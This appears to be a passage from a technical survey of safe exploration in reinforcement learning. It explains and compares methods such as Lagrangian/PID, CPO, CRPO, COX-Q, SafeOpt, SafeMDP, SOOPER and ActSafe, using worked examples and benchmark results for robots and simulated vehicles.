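Liaw and Plaut build a method on this assumption for agents that can always decline to act. In each of T rounds the agent sees an input x, a list of n numbers, and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, which means running a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1, but there is no limit to how much it can lose. The origin, x = 0, stands for the most familiar kind of input, where committing is known to pay, and distance from the origin measures unfamiliarity. The reward for committing is smooth in the sense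 that it changes by at most L per unit of distance:

| r(x) − r(x′) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

If distant inputs are so common that the average distance is infinite, there is a reward function for which any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms risk this because they begin by trying every action once. But caution is not always enough. Suppose there are T rounds and every input lies at distance T. Committing might always earn 1, or it might lose LT − 1 each time, and the agent can find out which only by committing. An agent that never commits may forgo a total of T, while one that commits even once may lose about LT, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

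Between these extremes, their algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and divide it into small cubes, with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If the new input falls outside the region, abstain.
3. If it falls inside, take the average reward from earlier commitments in the same cube. Add a margin for chance, which shrinks as the number of commitments grows, and a margin of L√n·w for variation within the cube.
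4. If the sum is below zero, the cube is almost certainly harmful, so abstain there from now on. Otherwise commit and update the average.

Inside the region, the algorithm commits in every cube until the evidence shows that committing there is a mistake. Only the region's radius protects against disaster. Committing has a positive expected reward at the origin, so smoothness implies that committing on an input at distance d loses at most Ld on average. For a run of 500,000 rounds, the radius is about 13, so no commitment has an expected loss much above 13L.

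If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P( ‖x‖ ≥ ln T )

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is the price of abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. Average regret per round does shrink to zero, but slowly when inputs have many dimensions: the power of T in the first term is 2/3 for one dimension and 11/12 for ten.

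In simulations with one-dimensional inputs, a standard algorithm did well when extreme inputs were rare. It failed badly when they were common and committing on them was harmful, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. When committing is always good, however, the cautious algorithm needlessly gives up the reward on every input outside a radius of 13, which is about 5 per cent of the heavy-tailed inputs used in the simulations.

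The guarantee does not rule out disaster. The radius grows with the planned number of rounds T, reaching about 21 for a billion rounds, so a longer run allows larger single losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T. A team that cannot tolerate a loss greater than M should cap the radius slightly below M/L, because some cubes overlap the edge. The agent will then never learn about anything further out.

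Smoothness also fails at many physical hazards. At the top of the stairs, moving one centimetre can raise the loss from 0 to 1,000. L is then at least 100,000 per metre, so if the tolerable loss is 10, the trusted radius is at most a tenth of a millimetre. But distance to the edge changes gradually, so the agent can learn a limit on that distance from nearby experience far more easily than a limit on falls.

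### What the agent may try

| What the team has | What the agent may try | What would make this unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the dangers | Only actions in a setting where someone can repair any result | An overlooked way to do permanent damage |
| Accurate dynamics and a known limit | Any action that, by calculation, keeps a way to stop in time | Wear, a new load or a wet floor |
| A safe policy with known slack, and a bound on the cost of any run | New behaviour in a small, calculated share of runs | A run that costs more than the bound |
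| A simulator of unknown accuracy | Anything in simulation, nothing yet on the real machine | Treating a low simulated cost as proof |
| Randomised simulators that probably bracket reality | A policy trained with a penalty for disagreement, starting with a large λ | An error that all the simulators share |
| A varied controller that stays in the safe set | The controller's own range of actions, while the agent learns from the results | Variation that carries the controller out of the safe set |
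| Records or demonstrations of safe runs only | Offline training, then supervised trials of actions common in the records | States or actions missing from the records |
| A harmless way to abstain, and a known L | Inputs close enough to familiar ones that the worst loss is tolerable | A cliff edge, or too low a value of L |

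## Training under a cost budget

When a team can tolerate some harm during training, it can set a cost budget and let an algorithm search for the best policy within that budget. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) says practitioners would typically use the primal-dual method and CRPO to fine-tune a policy obtained from a simulator or stored data.

Training produces a series of policies π₀, π₁, …, π_K, and the agent usually acts with each one to collect the data for the next. Let J_R(π) be a policy's expected total reward and J_C(π) its expected total cost. A budget d can then apply in two ways:

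at the end of training: J_C(π_K) ≤ d

throughout training: J_C(π_k) ≤ d for every k from 0 to K

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) aim to meet the cost budget throughout training. Most popular algorithms guarantee this only at the end of training.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method, another name for the primal-dual method, combines reward and cost in one objective with an adjustable penalty weight λ, the multiplier:

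L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · ( J_C(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0

The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest L, where λ is set for each policy to make L as small as possible. If a policy is over budget, raising λ lowers L without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If it is within budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those within budget.

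In practice the algorithm alternates. While λ stays fixed, the term λd is a constant, so improving the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step. The algorithm then measures the policy's cost and moves λ in the direction that lowers L, with step size α:

λ ← max( 0, λ + α · ( J_C(π) − d ) )

With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 40 and a step size of 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.15. If the next policy has a measured cost of 20, the multiplier falls by 0.05.

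Kushwaha and colleagues note that under suitable conditions this procedure finds the constrained optimum, though the optimum may be a mixture of policies. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a fast route (reward 10, cost 2) and a slow one (reward 4, cost 0), with a budget of 1. It takes the fast route while λ is below 3 and the slow one while λ is above 3. Each update on the fast route raises λ by α and each update on the slow route lowers it by α, so λ stays near 3 and the agent keeps alternating between the routes. The average cost meets the budget, but the fast route costs twice the budget each time the agent takes it.

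### Why the cost oscillates

The cost also swings in less artificial problems, because the multiplier reflects past costs. As a crude model, suppose the pursuit of reward adds 5 to the cost at each update and the penalty subtracts 10λ, so the cost is steady when λ is 0.5. λ starts at 0, the cost and the budget are both 25, and the step size is 0.01. The cost climbs to 41 by the fifth update, while λ is only 0.43. The cost returns to the budget at the tenth update, but by then λ has reached 1.0, twice its steady value, and the cost drops to 9 before λ falls below 0.5. By the twentieth update λ is back at 0 and the cycle starts again.

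Stooke and colleagues recognised this as integral control, the engineering term for a controller that acts on the accumulated sum of past errors. The multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the model. Their remedy is PID control, which industry has long used for things like temperature and pressure:

λ = max( 0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂ )

Here Δ is the current excess over the budget, I is the running sum of past excesses, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, counted as zero if the cost fell. The three K's are tuning constants. The Δ term acts as soon as the cost goes over budget, and the ∂ term acts while the cost is still climbing towards the budget. In the crude model, keeping K_I at 0.01 and adding a K_P of 0.03 lowers the peak cost from 41 to 34, and the cost then settles near 25. The cost is still over budget for the first ten updates.

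In simulations with a four-legged robot, the Δ term damped most of the swings and the ∂ term removed the overshoot. A larger step size alone also reduced the swings, but it made the penalty jump between extremes and the robot earned less reward. A fast-changing penalty conflicts with theory, since proofs that the Lagrangian method converges have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. But Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may break the budget before such a slow penalty takes full effect.

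### CPO: small steps that should stay within budget

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) designed constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, to keep every policy in training close to the budget. Their paper, *Constrained Policy Optimization*, replaces the slowly adjusted multiplier with a small constrained problem that the algorithm solves afresh at each update:

maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

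The advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward the agent can expect from action a in state s than from the current policy's average behaviour there. A_C is the same quantity for cost. If the current policy's cost is 22 and the budget is 25, the new policy's predicted cost may be at most 3 higher.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) predicts a new policy's cost from states that the current policy visited. The prediction is less reliable for a very different policy, which would visit other states. CPO therefore considers only policies in a trust region, where D, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and current policies' action probabilities, is at most δ. If no policy in this region is predicted to stay within the cost budget, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

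Achiam and colleagues prove that if the algorithm solves this problem exactly, the next policy satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε at 0.1, the allowance on top of the budget is 140. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so here the bound rules out nothing. They also derive an update that would provably keep every policy within budget, given a start within it, but its steps may be too small to be practical when γ is close to 1.

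The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In simulated tasks such as running in a circle without leaving a safe strip, CPO held the cost close to the limit. The Lagrangian method stayed roughly within budget on one of these tasks until about the 350th update, when the simulated robot learned to run and the cost jumped faster than the multiplier could rise. A fixed penalty did worse. With a weight of 1, costs were massive, and with a weight of 5, the robot never learned to earn any reward. CPO had help from a safety margin, an extra cost equal to the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

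### CRPO: switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses no multiplier. At each update, its algorithm, constraint-rectified policy optimisation, estimates the current policy's cost. If the estimate is at most d + η, where η is a small tolerance, the algorithm takes one step to increase reward. Otherwise it takes one step to reduce cost. With several budgets, it reduces the cost for any one that the policy exceeds. The algorithm responds immediately to a change in estimated cost because no multiplier has to grow or shrink first. The starting policy need not be within budget.

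After T updates, CRPO returns a policy drawn at random from those at which it took a reward step. For problems small enough to store a value for every state and action, Xu and colleagues prove that the expected excess over the budget and the expected shortfall in reward are each at most a constant times 1/√T. Reducing either bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many updates. With neural networks, the best earlier rate they cite for a primal-dual method is 1/T^(1/4), at which the same reduction would take ten thousand times as many. Both methods also have an approximation error when they use neural networks, and more updates do not remove it.

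The random draw leaves out every policy whose estimated cost was above d + η. Those policies did the most harm in training, and the theorem does not limit their costs. In tests on two simple balancing and swinging tasks, CRPO's costs started above their limits but fell below them much faster than those of the Lagrangian method.

| Method | At the end of training | Throughout training | Main conditions |
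|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | Meets the budget in the limit | No guarantee | The multiplier changes slowly; the policy updates converge |
| CPO | Within the budget plus an allowance | The same bound after each exact update | Some policy in the trust region meets the predicted budget |
| CRPO | Excess shrinks as 1/√T | No guarantee | Accurate cost estimates |

All of these guarantees concern expected cost, so none of them limits the harm in a single run.

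### The Safety Gym experiments of 2019

In November 2019 OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe its three robots in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*: a point that turns and moves, a two-wheeled car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target while avoiding dangerous patches of floor, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The layout is random and changes with each run. The three robots, three objectives and two levels of difficulty combine to give 18 constrained tasks.

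Each step with an unsafe contact added 1 to the cost, and the budget was 25 per run of 1,000 steps. The team trained the point and the car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per task. They compared CPO with two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), each with and without a Lagrangian penalty. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, scaled so that plain PPO scores 1.

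| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess over budget | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian versions came close to the budget by the end of training but lost most of the reward. CPO did not come close, contrary to the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors and inferred that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They had also left out CPO's learned safety margin, so the two sets of results are not quite comparable. With Doggo, the Lagrangian versions earned almost no reward (0.00 and 0.05), which shows that a robot can keep its costs down by not doing the task.

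Even if the algorithms had complied perfectly, a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 would have allowed 250,000 unsafe steps in a training run of 10 million. Ray and colleagues argue that algorithms of this kind, which neither store old experience nor learn a model, must keep having accidents to learn about them.

### COX-Q: limiting the cost of exploration

Off-policy algorithms need fewer trials because they store and reuse their experience. They can also collect data with an exploration policy that differs from the one they are training, so data collection can exceed the cost budget even when the trained policy stays within it. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, ICLR 2026) addresses this problem with an algorithm called COX-Q.

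COX-Q explores by shifting the policy's average action to increase an optimistic estimate of reward. While the predicted cost is within budget, it follows the reward gradient g_r, the direction in which that estimate rises fastest. When the predicted cost is over budget, it starts from g_r − λg_c, where g_c is the gradient of cost. If this direction would raise cost or lower reward, COX-Q replaces it with the nearest direction that does neither.

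Suppose an action consists of a speed and a steering angle, and the policy varies both equally. Let g_r be (2, 1), g_c be (1, 0) and λ be 1. The combined direction is (1, 1), which still speeds the vehicle up and so raises the cost. Removing the part along g_c leaves (0, 1), so the vehicle changes only its steering. This raises the predicted reward without changing the predicted cost.

The algorithm then chooses how far to shift the action. If the predicted cost is 3 below the limit and rises by 2 per unit of shift, the shift can be at most 1.5 units. If the predicted cost is already over the limit and the shift would raise it further, the algorithm leaves the action unchanged. COX-Q also reduces the maximum shift when recent costs have been too high.

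All this depends on the critics, the networks that predict future reward and cost. Training favours actions with low predicted cost, including some whose cost a critic has underestimated. COX-Q trains five critics for reward and five for cost. Each predicts quantiles, which describe the spread of possible totals as well as the average. The algorithm pools the quantiles and can discard the lowest for cost and the highest for reward, which counteracts underestimates of cost and overestimates of reward. It also uses disagreement among the critics to measure model uncertainty and guide exploration.

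On simulated robots with a speed limit, the training cost stayed near or below the budget, especially in the middle and late phases, and the test cost soon fell almost to zero. The paper gives this budget as 5 in one place and 25 in another. On five navigation tasks with a budget of 10, both costs exceeded the budget early on but ended below it. Accidents were rare in the data, so the critics underestimated cost, and the special exploration rule made little difference. Li and colleagues conclude that poor cost estimates were the main obstacle on these tasks.

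In another experiment, a simulated car trained for 512,000 steps in traffic. The comparison included a PID Lagrangian method, an off-policy method called CAL that deliberately estimates costs on the high side, and a version of ORAC, which explores optimistically without limiting the cost of doing so. Unsafe events were collisions and driving off the road, counted after the first 5,120 steps.

| Scenario | Measure | PID Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC version | COX-Q |
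|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Unsafe events in training | 3,697 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Overtaking | Collisions in 2,000 test runs | 331 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | Unsafe events in training | 4,969 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| Intersection | Collisions in 2,000 test runs | 183 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | Unsafe events in training | 5,513 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
| T-junction | Collisions in 2,000 test runs | 195 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

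COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC, and it had the fewest test collisions in two of the three scenarios. In the third, ORAC had 97 collisions, but its car also ran out of time in 887 runs, while COX-Q's never did. CAL had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in every scenario, so a team that cares mostly about harm during training might prefer CAL. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences are unreliable.

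None of these results is close to safe driving. Li and colleagues set the budget at 0.01 per run and the cost of a collision at 10. They deliberately chose a limit this strict so that the car would stay over budget and the conflict rule would stay in use. In the overtaking tests, COX-Q's collisions and off-road events amount to a cost of about 0.5 per run, 50 times the limit. Li and colleagues attribute the poor overtaking results partly to simulated cars that change lanes instantly and without signalling.

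### When a budget is enough

In a simulator, accidents waste only computing time, so the policy needs to meet the budget only at the end of training. The Lagrangian method is a sensible first choice there, preferably with the PID terms, because it is easy to add to an existing algorithm and does not need a safe starting policy.

On a real machine, these methods can be acceptable if each harm is small and repairable and the team is prepared to pay for the total. A budget of 25 scuffs per run means about 10,000 scuffs over 400 training runs, plus any overshoot. The team should plot the cost of every policy in training, including exploratory actions, and stop the run if the cost reaches a preset level. The full plot is needed because the final cost can be low even if the cost peaked earlier, and an average over training can hide that peak.

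The Lagrangian method fails for a harm like the cleaning robot's fall because the measured cost is zero until the robot falls. If the multiplier starts at zero, it stays there until then, and the robot trains as if there were no budget. Starting with a large multiplier may not help, because a cost model trained without accidents can predict a cost of zero, as described earlier. CPO and CRPO have the same problem if they learn about cost only from experience. Wendl and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds with high probability from the first run, but it requires a safe initial policy and a model with reliable bounds on its errors.

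## Expanding outward from a known safe set

The algorithms in the previous section learn about harm mainly by causing it. An agent can instead start in states the team already knows are safe, collect data there, and move outward only as far as the data justify. Before trying a new state, the agent must predict that the state is safe, be able to reach it safely, and be able to get back.

### The way back

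Moldovan and Abbeel started with the last part. They imagine that someone recalls the agent at a random time T, and they accept an exploration policy only if some return policy would then bring the agent home with high enough probability:

P( the agent gets home after a recall at time T ) ≥ safety level

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. With a safety level of 0.98, the agent may explore anything that leaves it at least a 98 per cent chance of getting home.

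A list of forbidden states is not enough to keep an agent safe, because safety can depend on how often the agent visits a state. If a plank has a 10 per cent chance of breaking at each crossing, a robot has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one crossing but only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten. Knowing that a way back exists is not enough either. Suppose the exit from a room is on the left in half of the plausible maps and on the right in the other half, and the wrong choice is fatal. The robot knows there is an exit but not which side it is on.

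The third rule, planning with the average of the plausible maps, is also misleading. Suppose a door is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged map, each push has an independent one-half chance of opening the door, so the chance that ten pushes all fail is only 1 in 1,024. The robot's actual chance of being stuck is one half, because every push has the same result.

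Deciding whether any acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore solve an easier problem with a stricter condition. Their algorithm plans with the averaged map but subtracts a penalty for uncertain moves. In their terrain tests, the penalty for a move that succeeds with probability p was 2p(1 − p), which is zero when the outcome is certain. Half that penalty would have been enough, so the agent was more cautious than necessary.

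Safety constraints still improved exploration in a simulation of a rover on a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars. An unrestricted explorer soon got stuck in a crater, and over 15,000 steps it reduced the uncertainty of its height map, measured as entropy, by 3,214 units. The reduction was 7,680 with a safety level of 0.98 and 35,975 with a level of 0.70. A planner that used the averaged map without the penalty did as badly as the unrestricted explorer.

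### How one measurement certifies the next

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, set aside the problem of return and obtained stronger guarantees. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, chooses among settings rather than moving between states. One application was choosing stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where no trial should cause pain. Each setting x has an unknown score f(x), which must never fall below a threshold h.

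SafeOpt models the score with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting. The standard deviation is small near settings that the algorithm has tested and larger further away. From these it computes a lower confidence bound:

l(x) = μ(x) − √β · σ(x)

A larger β makes the bound more cautious. Like Liaw and Plaut's method, the algorithm also needs a smoothness constant L, which here limits how fast the score can change. A setting x′ is then safe to try if some setting x already known to be safe satisfies

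l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two.

Suppose the cleaning robot drives towards the stairs and always starts braking 50 centimetres from the edge. The team wants to know how fast it can go and still stop at least 10 centimetres from the edge. The setting is the speed, and the score is the clearance, which is the distance left to the edge when the robot has stopped. The team knows that 0.5 metres per second is safe and that each extra metre per second reduces the clearance by at most 80 centimetres.

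After some trials at 0.5 metres per second, the lower bound on the clearance is 41.75 centimetres. That is 31.75 centimetres above the threshold, and 31.75/80 is just over 0.39, so the robot may try 0.89 metres per second. The table continues the process for a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared, assuming that each lower bound is 2 centimetres below the true clearance. Speeds are rounded down.

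| Speed tested (m/s) | Lower bound on clearance (cm) | Highest speed now certified (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 41.8 | 0.89 |
| 0.89 | 28.2 | 1.11 |
| 1.11 | 17.2 | 1.19 |
| 1.19 | 12.6 | 1.22 |
| 1.22 | 10.8 | 1.22 |

The steps get shorter as the clearance shrinks, and the process stops at 1.22. The true limit is 1.26, but the robot cannot establish this because of the measurement error and the rounding.

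SafeOpt considers only the certified settings that might be the best and those where a good result could certify new ones. Among these, it tests the one with the widest confidence interval. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every trial stays at or above the threshold and the algorithm finds a setting close to the best one it can reach safely. The best reachable setting may not be the best overall. If a treatment works at high doses but is harmful at medium ones, an algorithm that starts from low doses will never reach the high ones.

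*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a flying robot. SafeOpt suits this task because a controller may have only a few parameters.

### Safe, reachable and returnable

An agent that moves through an environment cannot simply pick any certified state, as SafeOpt picks a setting. It has to get there, and it must not become stuck. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined SafeOpt's certificate with the requirement of return. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state s to its certified set only if all three of these conditions hold:

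1. Safe: l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some state s′ in the certified set.
2. Reachable: one action leads from the certified set to s.
3. Returnable: a path leads from s back to the certified set, and every state on it meets the first condition.

For the cleaning robot, a sunken room with a 5-centimetre step at the door might meet the first two conditions but not the third. The robot could drop in unharmed but would be unable to climb back out.

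SafeMDP moves to the most uncertain certified state that could help enlarge the safe set, takes a measurement, and updates its model. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state. The proof requires a finite set of states and exact knowledge of where each action leads, so only the safety of the states is unknown.

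They tested SafeMDP on a simulated 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars with a hill and a crater. Slopes steeper than 30 degrees could damage the rover, so they set the limit at 25. In 525 iterations SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and attempted no unsafe action. Versions that lacked part of the method did much worse:

- Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target.
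- Without the safety condition, it drove over the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move.
- Without a preference for states that could enlarge the set, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The experiment used much narrower confidence bounds than the theorem requires. For the proof, Turchetta and colleagues set β to

β = 2B + 300 · γ_t · log³(t/δ)

Here B limits how complex the safety function can be, γ_t is the most that t measurements can reveal about it, and δ is the permitted failure probability. Even if B and γ_t are only 1, the lower bound after ten measurements with a δ of 0.1 is 171 standard deviations below the estimate. The experiment used a β of 2, so its lower bound was 1.4 standard deviations below the estimate. If the Gaussian model is right, the true value lies below that bound about 8 per cent of the time. The experiment's clean result is therefore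 evidence that the method can work with practical settings, but the theorem does not cover those settings.

These methods are also hard to scale. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* notes that most of them divide the domain into discrete points. A robot described by 20 joint angles and speeds, each divided into ten values, has 10²⁰ states, too many to certify one by one. The paper also notes that the way these methods use smoothness adds another critical setting to choose.

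### SOOPER: a safe policy in reserve

SOOPER, the algorithm that Wendl and colleagues introduced, does not list safe states. The team gives it a prior policy that is safe but not very good at the task, perhaps trained in a simulator or from recorded data. A new policy then controls the real system for as long as the prior policy could still take over and finish the run within the cost budget. The prior policy thus serves as the fallback controller. (A later section covers fallback controllers that engineers design by hand.)

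The algorithm first needs a prediction of what the prior policy would cost from any point. It learns a model of the environment with an estimate μ(s, a) of the next state and an uncertainty σ(s, a). Any dynamics f that stay within a set distance of the estimate count as plausible:

| f(s, a) − μ(s, a) | ≤ β · σ(s, a)

In practice the model is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task, and the spread of their predictions measures the model's uncertainty. As data accumulate, the set of plausible models shrinks.

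Ideally, SOOPER would find the highest cost that the prior policy could incur under any plausible model. That is too hard to compute, so it uses the estimated model and adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵏ · ( c(s_k, a_k) + κ · σ(s_k, a_k) ) ]

The sum runs over a trajectory that starts in state s with action a and then follows the prior policy. The ordinary cost is c, and γ is the discount factor. If κ is large enough, Q is, with high probability, at least as high as the true expected cost. SPiDR penalises disagreement between simulators in much the same way.

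At each step t, the new policy proposes an action a. SOOPER carries it out if

C + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

where C is the discounted cost so far in the run and d is the budget. Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action.

Suppose the budget is 10, the accumulated cost is 6 and the discount weight γᵗ is 0.8. If Q is 4, the total is 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2, so the new policy continues. If Q is 6, the total is 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 10.8, so the agent rejects the proposed action and the fallback acts instead. Switching after the total passed 10 would be too late, but the check at the previous step showed that the prior policy could finish from the current state within the budget, on average.

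### Training that ends where the fallback would take over

Between runs on the real system, SOOPER trains the new policy inside the learned model, where mistakes are harmless. A simulated run ends at the point where the switching rule would hand control to the prior policy. The new policy then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there.

If the prior policy would earn 30 from some state and a better route within the budget would earn 50, the new policy loses 20 by calling the fallback. Training therefore favors slowing down before a tight corner to avoid handing over control. If no better route exists, the new policy loses little by handing over. Ending the episode early now enforces the cost limit, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy without a multiplier.

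The policy also receives an exploration bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ · ( r̃(s_t, a_t) + b · σ(s_t, a_t) ) ]

Here r̃ is the reward with the early ending included, and b sets the size of the bonus. Without the bonus, the policy might keep taking a mediocre route and never collect the data the switching rule needs to permit a better one. On the real system, the switching rule still checks every action the bonus encourages.

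Under their assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove that every run's expected discounted cost stays within the budget, with high probability. They also bound the total reward lost during learning, compared with the best policy within the budget, by a constant times

Γ^(7/2) · √N

after N runs, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. The average loss per run therefore shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N. That is plausible for very smooth dynamics but not for rough ones.

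### What SOOPER achieved

Wendl and colleagues first trained prior policies in simulators with deliberately wrong physics, then continued learning in simulators with the correct physics. They compared SOOPER with CRPO, SAILR and a primal-dual method, starting all four from the same prior policies. Like SOOPER, SAILR falls back on a backup policy. Over five tasks, with five random seeds each and averages over 128 runs, SOOPER was the only method to stay within the budget on every task throughout training. On each task, it earned about as much reward as, or more than, the best of the other methods that stayed within the budget.

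The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives commands 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and in the system that tracked its position. Hitting a tyre at high speed incurred a higher cost than touching it gently, and leaving the arena also incurred a cost. Across five seeds, training on the real car roughly doubled the reward of a prior policy that came from a simulator, and the measured cost stayed within the constraint throughout. In a second test, the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the constraint. These costs are averages, so they do not show that every run satisfied the constraint.

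In an ablation where simulated runs did not end at the fallback, the policy had no signal that it was relying on the prior policy and failed to reach the best safe performance. A variant that kept the switching rule but trained with CRPO also stayed safe, but learned more slowly and ended with less reward.

The prior policy also helps the agent learn the task. In one navigation task, Wendl and colleagues made the goal harder to find by halving its radius from 0.3 to 0.15. Policies that started from scratch did not learn the task in 200 runs, even with a fallback to keep them safe. A policy that started from the prior and used simple braking as its fallback met the cost limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

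### Exploring before pursuing reward

*ActSafe* (As et al., 2024) separates exploration from the task. Its algorithm starts with a set of safe policies and ignores the task's reward for a fixed number of runs. In each run, it considers only the policies that meet the budget under every plausible model, and picks the one expected to pass through the most uncertain parts of the model. More policies qualify as the uncertainty falls. After these runs, the algorithm starts pursuing the task's reward.

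The first phase is useful because a policy that pursues reward alone may never gather the data needed to certify the best policy. As and colleagues prove that all runs meet the budget in expectation, with high probability, and that the final policy is nearly the best among those the process can reach. But their bound on the length of the first phase grows with at least the sixth power of run length, so doubling the run length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

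In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe explored for ten runs without any unsafe behaviour. A version that ignored the uncertainty in its estimated model did behave unsafely, though it later earned more reward. In the tests with camera images, As and colleagues allowed 200,000 steps of data collection without penalising unsafe behaviour, because a randomly initialised neural network cannot predict danger. Violations fell sharply after that, but the experiment does not show safe exploration from the first step. On a real machine, the team would need another way to make those initial steps safe.

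Wendl and colleagues object that a separate exploration phase uses runs on a policy unrelated to the task, and that this policy can perform arbitrarily badly during the phase. SOOPER's bonus lets the agent explore and earn reward in the same run. Their main experiments do not include ActSafe, so the objection is based on theory. A separate phase may still be worthwhile if the team has several tasks planned, since the same model can be used for all of them.

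### How far a safe set can grow

Even a perfect explorer may have to stop before it has found every safe state. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes where exploration stops. Its model assigns each state–action pair a set of possible next states. A feasible zone is a set of state–action pairs that the agent can stay within forever without breaking a limit, whichever of the possible next states occurs.

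Safe equilibrium exploration alternates between computing the largest feasible zone under the current model and collecting data throughout that zone to rule out possible next states. A more precise model allows a larger zone, which supplies more data. The process ends at an equilibrium, where the zone cannot grow and the model cannot improve. With finitely many states and actions, it reaches this equilibrium in a finite number of rounds.

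Yang and colleagues also prove that expansion needs some form of continuity. To enlarge the zone, the agent must rule out possible outcomes outside it, but all of its data come from inside.

In simulation, the method broke no limits and found all of the largest possible zone for a point that accelerates along a line, 96 per cent of it for a vehicle steering round an obstacle, and 52 per cent for a pendulum. The pendulum shortfall may come from the equilibrium itself or from an approximation that the algorithm uses because the exact computation is too hard.

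The result for the accelerating point depended sharply on what the agent knew at the start. When it knew the exact dynamics within two units of its resting state, it found the whole zone. When it knew them only within one unit, it found 0.44 per cent of the zone. If a safe set does not grow, a team may therefore need to start with a slightly larger set rather than collect more data from the original one.

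The method does not yet scale to complicated robots. In the worst case, its computing time grows with the cube of the number of state–action pairs. In a problem with three state variables and one action variable, halving the grid spacing gives 16 times as many pairs and about 4,000 times as much computation, not counting any growth in the sets of possible next states.

### What the guarantees depend on

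| Method | What the team must supply | Limit during learning | Starting each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | A safe setting, smoothness constants | Score in every trial | Each trial is independent |
| SafeMDP | Connected safe states, smoothness constants, exact effects of actions | Safety of every state | No reset needed |
| ActSafe | Safe policies, a calibrated model | Expected total cost per run | Reset |
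| SOOPER | A safe prior policy, smoothness constants, a calibrated model | Expected discounted cost per run | Reset |
| Safe equilibrium exploration | A model that includes the true dynamics, a smoothness constant | Safety of every state | The agent can start in any state |

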